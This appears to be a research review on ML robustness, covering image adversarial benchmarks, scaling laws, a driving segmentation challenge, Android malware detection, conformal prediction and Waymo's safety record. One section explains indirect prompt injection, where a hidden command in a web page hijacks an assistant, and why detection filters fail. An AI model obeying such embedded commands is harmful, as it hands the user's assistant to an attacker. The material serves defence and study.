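Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced AutoAttack, a standard way to test a model against several attacks, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines two versions of PGD with two other attacks, and counts the model as failing on an image if any of the four succeeds. Its settings are fixed, so nobody can weaken it by choosing them badly.

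*RobustBench* is a public leaderboard that ranks models using a fixed test, AutoAttack. Developers can end up designing defences that suit this test, so the organisers invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, especially where AutoAttack seems to have overestimated a model's robustness.

On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the record accuracy under attack rose from Mądry and colleagues' 46% in 2017 to 71.1% in 2023. It was 75.3% when *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the leaderboard in July 2026. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, a transformer described in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) reached 47.6%, and the top result in Bunzel's survey was 62.1%. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so these records have stood for about two years. That may reflect declining interest in the benchmark as much as slower progress.

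Both records belong to *MeanSparse* (2024), a small modification to networks already trained adversarially. It replaces values close to their average with the average itself before each activation function. This blocks small variations that an attacker could exploit, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. Blocking them can also interfere with gradients, so independent adaptive attacks would be particularly useful here.

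These records are upper bounds, and the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is still 40.4%, for a different network.

### Whether scale will solve it

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked whether larger models and more data would be enough. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million artificial images of varying quality, then fitted formulas to the results. In the simplest case, with perfect artificial images, the loss is

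L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the other symbols are constants estimated from the experiments. Making N and D larger shrinks the first two terms but leaves E, the part of the loss that scale cannot remove.

The formulas showed that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. A network with less than a third as many parameters did better with the same amount of training computation, and a bigger training run reached 73.7% robust accuracy, then a record. But the formulas also predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ calculations, about a billion times the computation behind the record. This would take roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

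To find out why there should be a limit, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified them without seeing the originals first. Assuming people would recognise every image that the model got right, average human accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable. In 39% of those, the attack had produced what looked like a different object, and most of the human judges gave the same wrong answer as the model.

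The agreement between the two figures is suggestive, but three team members are a very small sample. The attacks were also designed to fool the network, so the 90.5% does not measure how well people would do against attacks aimed at them. The 10³⁰ estimate extends a curve across nine orders of magnitude and assumes the training methods of 2024, so better methods could reduce it greatly.

The study still makes a strong case against relying on scale alone. It also shows that 100% is the wrong target for this benchmark, because some permitted changes alter what the picture shows. Removing these invalid images raises the model's score to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. The gap stays at about 17 points, so the invalid images do not explain why the model does worse than people.

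*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) examined four adversarially trained ImageNet models and 17 others from RobustBench, and concluded that a high robustness score does not mean that a model categorizes images as people do.

### What robustness costs

Papers on robust models usually report accuracy with and without an attack, but not the accuracy of a comparable ordinary model. Bunzel added that comparison for 186 models. On ImageNet, robust models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same or the closest standard design. The average gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. The CIFAR figures are less certain because many of the designs had no published results for an ordinary model, so Bunzel used results from a related design.

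Whether robust training is worth the loss of accuracy on unaltered images depends on how often attacks happen. The average robust ImageNet model gets 73.1% of unaltered images and 46.7% of attacked ones right. A comparable ordinary model gets about 81.6% of unaltered images right and, in the worst case, no attacked ones. If all errors are equally bad, the robust model makes fewer mistakes only when attackers alter more than about 15% of the images. Few systems face attacks that often. Robust training makes sense mainly where an error caused by an attacker does far more damage than an ordinary one, as when a security system lets in an intruder.

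Experiments suggest that much of the accuracy lost in robust models comes from limited data and imperfect methods, although theorists have argued that some loss is unavoidable. Bartoldson and colleagues' record model, trained largely on artificial images, classified 93.7% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, against an average of 87.5% for robust models on the leaderboard. *Generalist++* (2025) describes a training method that raised accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images from 64.0% to 65.5% and accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.9 points. These gains on both measures show that the older method had not reached the limit of what is possible, but not that the gap can close completely. In Bunzel's survey, even the best robust ImageNet model was 12.2 points behind the best ordinary one.

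Averages also hide the unfairness that Xu and colleagues found, since some classes of images are affected worse than others. ELSA also lists a tension between robustness and privacy, but the evidence on it is harder to summarize in a single figure like Bunzel's.

### Language models and untrusted text

The image research has a clear definition of success, but ELSA's case study on language models describes a more basic problem. Developers train these models to follow instructions, but the models receive instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. If a user asks an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a hidden command, the assistant may obey it, giving the page's author control of the assistant. This is called indirect prompt injection. ELSA's coordinator Mario Fritz was among the researchers who described it in 2023 and showed that it worked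 on Bing Chat, which was already in public use.

No small perturbation set describes such attacks, because the size of a change to a text is a poor guide to its effect. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request, while adding three pages of background may leave it the same. The number of possible texts is not the obstacle, since B(x) is already astronomically large for a small photograph. An attacker who controls a web page can also write as much as they like. Any limit tight enough to be useful for a proof would exclude most real attacks. If it were loosened to include them, it would also allow changes that ought to alter the answer.

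Success is also harder to measure for language models. An image classifier's answer is right or wrong, but someone has to judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful or whether an assistant has done something its user did not want. Javier Rando and colleagues argued in 2025 that adversarial problems are less clearly defined for language models than for images, and harder to solve and evaluate. The history of image defences supports their view, since researchers took years to find the errors in evaluations of those defences, even with an agreed perturbation set and a correct label for every picture.

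Researchers can still measure progress on narrow tasks. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) analysed data from Howe and colleagues on adversarial training for spam filters built from Pythia, a family of open language models. The goal was to reduce an attack's success rate to 10% or less while keeping accuracy within two points of its starting value. The computation needed grew with model size N as N^0.60, more slowly than the computation used for the original training. As a share of the original training computation, it therefore fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

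This is more encouraging than the results for images, but the target is modest, since a spammer who sends ten messages could still expect one to get through. The result also depended on the attack used in training, and no model of any size reached the target when trained against a weaker one. A spam filter has only two possible outputs, so the result may not carry over to an assistant that can browse, write and send email.

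Published defences for general-purpose models have repeatedly failed once attackers adapted to them. ELSA compares fixing one weakness after another to a game of "Whack-A-Mole". A simple filter for hidden instructions may not detect a disguised command, while a filter built from a more capable language model may follow it. A supervisor that never reads the untrusted text avoids this problem, but it cannot check whether a summary misrepresents its source. ELSA finds it "hard to imagine a foolproof solution".

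### Limiting what an attack can do

The alternative is to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and restrict what can happen next. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues developed this idea in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a meeting time in an email and add it to a calendar. One model receives only the user's request and writes the plan: read the email, extract a time, create an entry. Another model reads the email, but it can only return the time and has no access to tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks every action against a set of rules.

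A command hidden in the email can't add a step to the plan, because the model that wrote the plan never processed that text. This protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack, so it also covers new wording. It is close to the kind of guarantee ELSA wants, but it applies only to the system's actions, not to the model's robustness.

This design makes the assistant less flexible. A busy user might reasonably ask it to "do whatever this email asks", but the assistant cannot plan for that request without reading the email. Someone also has to write the rules, and strict rules will block legitimate actions or make the assistant interrupt the user for approval.

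The design does not protect the content of the data either. The email can still contain a false meeting time, which the assistant will put in the calendar. If the task is to summarise a web page, an attacker may be able to distort the summary without triggering any forbidden action. The design also offers little protection against users who deliberately misuse their own assistant, since it treats their requests as trusted.

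## Tests and field records under changed conditions

Two public benchmarks had shown before ELSA wrote its agenda that models also fail when nobody attacks them. ImageNet-C (2019) applied 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, noise and fog, to ImageNet photographs, and standard classifiers lost much of their accuracy. WILDS (2021) collected ten datasets in which the test data differ from the training data in ways that occur naturally, such as tissue slides from a new hospital or wildlife photographs from new camera sites. Models did substantially worse on the shifted data in every dataset, and training methods designed for distribution shift mostly failed to close the gap.

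### Street scenes

ELSA's driving benchmark became the BRAVO challenge. *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024* (Vu, Valle and colleagues, 2024) describes the challenge as an initiative within ELSA. Models had to assign every pixel of a street scene to one of 19 classes, such as road, person or car. In the main track, teams could train for this task only on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs taken mostly in German cities in fair weather, but they could start from a network already trained on other images.

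Two of the six test sets contain real photographs. One shows streets in fog, rain, snow or darkness, and the other shows objects that rarely appear on roads. The organisers made the other four by editing Cityscapes images to add simulated raindrops on the lens, light flares or unfamiliar objects, or to replace the surfaces of roads and pavements with random backgrounds.

Each model received two scores out of 100. The segmentation score S combines accuracy with how well the model's confidence separates correct pixels from wrong ones. The detection score D measures how well the model recognises that an object belongs to no class it knows. The BRAVO index is their harmonic mean:

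index = 2SD / (S + D)

The harmonic mean marks down a model that is good at only one task. One entry scored 66.3 for segmentation and 22.5 for detection, so its index was 33.6, whereas the ordinary average of the two scores is 44.4.

The winner, from Eindhoven University of Technology, scored 69.8 and 88.1, for an index of 77.9. The organisers' best baseline reached 47.1. The winning team used a simple design. They added a single linear layer to DINOv2, a vision network pretrained without labels on a very large image collection, and trained the result on Cityscapes.

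Pretraining seems to explain much of the gain. The smallest version of DINOv2 scored 69.9, while a network of the same size pretrained on the much smaller ImageNet dataset scored 54.1. Most of the difference was in detecting unknown objects (70.6 against 47.6). The two networks also learned by different methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of more data. Larger networks helped only up to a point, since the largest DINOv2 scored slightly lower than the second largest.

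A second track let teams train on up to seven driving datasets, some of them computer-generated, but its best index was only 62.6. Vu and colleagues call this their most surprising finding, but the winner of the main track did not appear in the second, which weakens the comparison. A fairer comparison comes from a Prague team that entered nearly the same model in both tracks. With a second training dataset, the model's segmentation score rose from 46.1 to 52.3 and its detection score fell from 83.5 to 72.7, so the index barely changed. Training on more varied roads may make a model better at labelling familiar things and worse at detecting unfamiliar ones, though one pair of results can't establish that.

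Across all submissions, the two scores were uncorrelated (R = −0.05). A developer who measures only segmentation therefore learns almost nothing about how a model will handle an unexpected object, such as a sofa on the motorway. Scores under different kinds of poor visibility were correlated, however. The correlation with scores in real rain was 0.94 for artificial flares and 0.80 for artificial raindrops. These results support ELSA's "what-if" testing, which relies on artificial changes.

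The UNCV workshop's *BRAVO Challenge* ran again in 2025, with a new track for models trained on synthetic scenes. *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026) describes another 2025 competition, which extended such tests to new camera viewpoints, degraded signals and different vehicles or robots.

### Malware that attackers change and malware that evolves

ELSA's other use case, Android malware, led to a competition in 2025. Its organisers, Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, in *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, were also the lead authors of the agenda's robustness chapter. Teams trained detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, and the organisers tested them on apps from 2020 to 2022 in three tracks:

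- In the first, the attacker changes the list of features that represents an app. The list has about 1.46 million yes-or-no entries, such as whether the app requests a certain permission or contacts a certain network address. The attacker knows the features and can query the detector without limit, but does not know its design.
- In the second, the attacker alters the app itself and has to keep it working, without knowing the detector or its features.
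- The third has no attacker. It measures how well detectors work on four successive sets of newer apps.

In the first two tracks, a detector was allowed to flag at most 1% of harmless apps as malware. Without this cap, a detector could win by flagging every app.

For the third track, the organisers used Area Under Time (AUT), which averages performance over successive periods. They scored each period by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of malware caught and the share of alarms that are correct. AUT takes the mean score of each neighbouring pair of periods and then averages those means. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give pair means of 0.8 and 0.6, so the AUT is 0.7.

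The table shows results from *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025), whose detector won the first track. The organisers' baselines were DREBIN, a linear model from 2014, and SecSVM, a version of DREBIN that spreads its weights more evenly.

| Detector | Malware caught, no attack | 25 features changed | 100 features changed | Working apps altered | AUT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% | 0.782 |
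| SecSVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 5.4% | 11.7% | 0.771 |
| SVM-CB | 75.4% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 0.760 |
| C-PCT | 59.6% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% | 0.616 |
| DREBIN | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0% | 3.8% | 0.793 |

Changing 25 of 1.46 million features hid almost all malware from DREBIN. DeepTrust did far better, but it still missed four in five malicious apps after 100 changes. Its performance barely dropped on apps that were altered but still worked, though it did not officially compete in that track.

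DeepTrust passes each app through a sequence of networks. The first, which has had strong adversarial training, flags the app if it is very confident. Otherwise the app goes to a second network, trained differently, and if that one does not settle the case, the app goes back to the first. In tests of simpler versions, Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues found that using networks in sequence worked better than averaging them. With 25 features changed, one network alone caught 31% of the malware, the average of that network and an ordinary one caught 21%, and the same two in sequence caught 40%.

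They attribute the benefit partly to unpredictability, because the attacker cannot tell which network produced the answer. Similar image defences failed against adaptive attacks, so this explanation is a reason for caution. The competition's attacker did not know DeepTrust's design, and an attack that targets each network in turn would be a much better test.

The competition results also provide a first, mostly negative answer to ELSA's question of whether resistance to attack slows the loss of accuracy over time. DREBIN, the easiest detector to fool with 100 changes, had the best AUT. SVM-CB, which limits the weight of features that are unstable over time, did worse than the plain DREBIN model it was meant to improve. Among the other four detectors, those that resisted feature changes better also tended to have higher AUTs, but ranking them by how well they caught unaltered malware gives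 much the same order. A simple explanation is that good detectors do well on newer apps whether or not they resist attacks.

DREBIN's lead may also come from raising fewer false alarms. In the first track, it wrongly flagged 0.36% of harmless apps, compared with 0.98% for DeepTrust. The third track had nine harmless apps for each malicious one. At that ratio, those rates would give DREBIN an F1 of about 0.86 and DeepTrust about 0.84, even though DeepTrust catches slightly more malware.

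AUT is also poorly suited to ELSA's question. A detector that stays at 0.7 throughout has the same AUT as one that falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.5, although only the second decays. To find out whether a defence slows decay, researchers need to compare how steeply scores fall for similar detectors with and without the defence.

### Guarantees about uncertainty

ELSA also wants models to signal when their predictions are unreliable. The BRAVO winner was well calibrated, with confidence that differed from its accuracy by about two percentage points on average, compared with 31 for the best baseline. However, its confidence was much less useful for finding individual mistakes. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of correctly labelled pixels would also accept 39% of the wrong ones. A variant with a more elaborate final stage labelled pixels slightly more accurately, but a threshold set the same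 way would accept 64% of its errors.

Conformal prediction offers a guarantee even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated. A developer sets aside 99 labelled images not used in training. For each one, the score is 1 minus the model's confidence in the correct class, so a high score means a poor prediction. With a target error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. For a new image, the system returns every class whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8, it returns every class with a confidence of at least 20%.

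The guarantee follows from ranking the scores. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99, its score for the correct class is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 scores. It therefore has a 90% chance of ranking in the first 90, and whenever it does, the set contains the correct class. The guarantee also holds for a bad model, but its sets are large and may be useless.

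The guarantee is an average, so a shift in the data can break it. Suppose a fifth of the images show night scenes, and the sets contain the right answer for 98% of day images and 58% of night images. The average is 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 58% = 90%. If the car later drives at night half the time, the average falls to 78%, even though only the mix of day and night images has changed.

If the developer knows the new mix, reweighting the calibration images corrects the average. Each night image gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each day image a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, which raises the threshold. This works only for conditions in the calibration set. If none of the 99 images shows snow, the developer cannot find the right threshold for snow by reweighting them.

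A weaker assumption is that the shift has a known limit. Let δ be the largest amount by which the probability of any event can differ between the old conditions and the new ones. The sets then contain the correct answer at least 90% − δ of the time. In the night example δ is 0.3, so the guarantee is only 60%, well below the actual 78%. A developer can also build in a margin. For δ = 0.05, choosing the 95th smallest score restores the 90% guarantee. For δ = 0.1, the developer would need the 100th smallest of 99 scores, which does not exist, so only a set that lists every class keeps the guarantee.

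Distributionally robust methods generalise this idea. The developer chooses a way to measure the distance between two populations of data and a maximum distance ρ, then sets the threshold for the worst population within that distance. The same idea can guide training:

minimise over θ: the maximum, over all populations Q within distance ρ of the training data, of the average loss L(θ, x, y) on Q

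Adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst change to each image. A similar method minimises it under the worst change in the whole population. WILDS tested a version that minimises the loss on the group where it is highest, such as one hospital's patients, and it rarely beat ordinary training.

The bound ρ or δ has the same role as ε in a robustness proof, but it is harder to justify. A developer can choose ε, for example by deciding to protect a model against pixel changes of up to 8/255. But ρ or δ has to cover how far future conditions, such as next winter's roads, will differ from this year's data, and the developer can check that only by collecting data from the new conditions. With labels for enough of that data, the developer could recalibrate and would not need the bound.

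When correct answers arrive after each prediction, the system can adjust as it goes. It starts with a 10% error target and updates it:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(0.1 − eₜ)

Here αₜ is the working target at step t, γ is a small step size, and eₜ is 1 if the last set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers the target, which makes the next sets larger. In the long run, the miss rate approaches 10% however the data change. This suits malware detection, where analysts eventually identify many of the apps that a detector missed. It is less useful in a moving car, which seldom receives the correct label for each pixel. Many of the misses could also occur on the first day of snow, because the 10% rate is only a long-run average.

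### A robotaxi fleet in use

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the largest public record of how a driving system performs outside tests. By the end of June 2026, it had recorded 271.3 million miles without a human driver and 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. That rate is 82% lower than the 3.77 it estimates for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious or fatal injuries were 95% less frequent, with about three compared to the 58 expected for human drivers.

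An independent study by IIHS, an American road-safety institute, supports the main result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024 and reports 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. There were 68% fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. This reduction was smaller in San Francisco, at 35%, and the rate in Austin was 4% higher than for human drivers, though the sample there was small.

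This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than the average human driver on the streets where they operate. But the data for both the cars and the human drivers come from places with little or no snowfall, so they can't be used to judge how the cars would cope with snow, one of the conditions that BRAVO tests. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles and where a serious problem appeared.

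In spring 2026, Waymo suspended freeway trips and recalled its fleet after 13 incidents at closed construction zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. It made corrections and gradually resumed the trips from late July. Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo cars then entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November and three more times on 9 November. Another car tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic.

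On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", and the company then paused freeway trips nationwide. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) discusses the ban alongside the company's crash record. The two are compatible because a car driving through a work zone can kill someone, but none of the incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they would not have counted as crashes even if the comparison had included freeways.

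Averages are a poor guide to rare cases such as closed lanes because common situations dominate the averages. The relevant rate is errors per closed lane encountered, but the published counts cover only the errors. Even a very large fleet has too little data on the rarest outcomes. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. Waymo acknowledges that it has not yet driven enough miles to test its effect on deaths.

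The software also changes as the cars drive more miles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from older miles. Waymo pools data from all its releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes for reliable statistics. Pooling can hide whether an update worked, and some updates have failed. The May corrections did not keep cars out of work zones, and American regulators are examining whether a software update in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), most of the school bus violations happened after the company said it had installed the fix.

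A crash record also cannot isolate the fault of one model. A car might enter a closed lane because its vision model missed the cones, because its map was out of date, or because its planning software chose the wrong route around an obstacle it had recognised. Another Waymo recall followed a collision in which the car had obeyed an officer's directions before something blocked its view of the officer. The car had evidently recognised the officer, so a test of its vision model on clear pictures of police might have found nothing wrong.

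A low crash rate does not show that the vision model is robust, because other sensors and remote staff can compensate for its mistakes, and other road users cause many of the crashes. The abstract of *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study, notes that driverless vehicles were unlikely to be the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash. ELSA objected that evaluators test models apart from the systems around them, but a record of the whole system does not show engineers which part to repair. For that, they need logs from inside the car and separate tests of each component.
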